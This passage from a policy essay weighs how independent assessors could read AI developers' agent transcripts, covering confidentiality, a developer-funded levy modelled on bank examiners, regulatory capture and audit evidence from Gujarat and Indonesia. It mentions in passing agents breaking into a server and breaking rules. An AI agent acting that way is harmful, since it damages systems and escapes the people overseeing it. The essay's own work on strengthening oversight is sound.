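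These reasons are plausible. A transcript that shows how an agent broke into a server is also a set of instructions for breaking into one. But the same document often contains both embarrassing and dangerous information, and the company usually decides which is which.

These reasons also justify limits on what assessors publish much better than limits on what they read, because assessors can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Every additional reader adds some risk of a leak, so a company can reasonably ask for precautions like these. But concern about competitors does little to explain why an assessor inside the building can't talk freely to the staff.

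Anthropic's publication terms are a reasonable compromise, because METR can publicly object to redactions it considers unjustified. A stronger version would send the unredacted report to somebody outside the company. OpenAI's committee is independent of the company's management but is still part of the OpenAI Foundation. A public examiner could read the same report and would have no tie to the company.

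### Paying from a levy

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, funds its work mainly through fees it charges those banks. A bank that dislikes its examiners can't stop paying or send them home, and the examiners can demand changes. METR has none of these powers or protections at Anthropic.

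A levy on AI developers could work in the same way. Each would pay into a pool, perhaps in proportion to how much its agents do, and an independent body would use the money to hire assessors and assign them to companies.

Reading a useful sample of records would not cost much. Suppose assessors read 3,000 random transcripts from a developer each month, at ten minutes per transcript and $50 an hour. That takes 500 hours and costs $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year. OpenAI spends more than that in a day searching its old logs. If the developer's agents produce a million transcripts a day, the levy comes to less than a tenth of a cent per transcript. Specialists would charge more than $50 an hour, and the longest transcripts take far more than ten minutes to read, but the cost could rise tenfold and still be under a cent per transcript produced.

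A levy does not guarantee independence, though. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could change regulators by changing their type of charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the lenders it supervised, which gave it a reason to attract and keep them. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to it in 2007. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. An AI levy would have the same weakness if developers could choose among several bodies, or if they ran the pool themselves.

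Public examiners, funded by taxes or fees, could do this work. Their main advantage is a legal right to the records, which no charity or hired auditor has. But a government can dismiss them, as the mass dismissal of inspectors general showed, or withhold their budget. Fees paid directly to the examiners' office would make the budget harder to withhold, but would not protect examiners from dismissal.

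Charities and journalists would still have a role, mainly because they can choose their own questions. For example, WIRED was free to ask about the May message board, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation. But its reporters had no way to open the records when OpenAI didn't answer.

### What the evidence favours

The evidence, mainly from Gujarat, favours assessors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, with someone else re-checking their work. Olken's study of road projects in Indonesia adds some support, since the prospect of a government audit reduced missing spending. For AI agents, the assessors would also need a legal right to open records, because paying them from a central pool would not stop a company from controlling access.

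The Gujarat experiment is limited evidence for how to oversee AI agents. It took place in one Indian state, and its auditors measured chimney emissions, which a second person could measure again and compare. Two careful people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether an agent broke a rule, so penalties based on re-checks would sometimes fall on honest assessors who had made reasonable judgements.

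Planted breaches would help, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. They would also make it possible to pay assessors bonuses for accuracy. Paying assessors for each breach they report would be a mistake, because it would reward them for reporting harmless transcripts.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified assessors. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If only three organisations are qualified, each will know that it will assess the same developer again within a few years. Rotation has another drawback, because a new team may need months to learn how a company's systems work.

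The audits in Illinois could provide better evidence from 2028. There will probably be too few large developers to divide into two groups, as the Gujarat experiment would require. But the state could plant some breaches in a sample of a developer's records and have two auditors examine it, one chosen by the developer and one assigned at random. If the auditors chosen by developers regularly found fewer of the planted breaches, the state would have a strong reason to stop letting developers choose.
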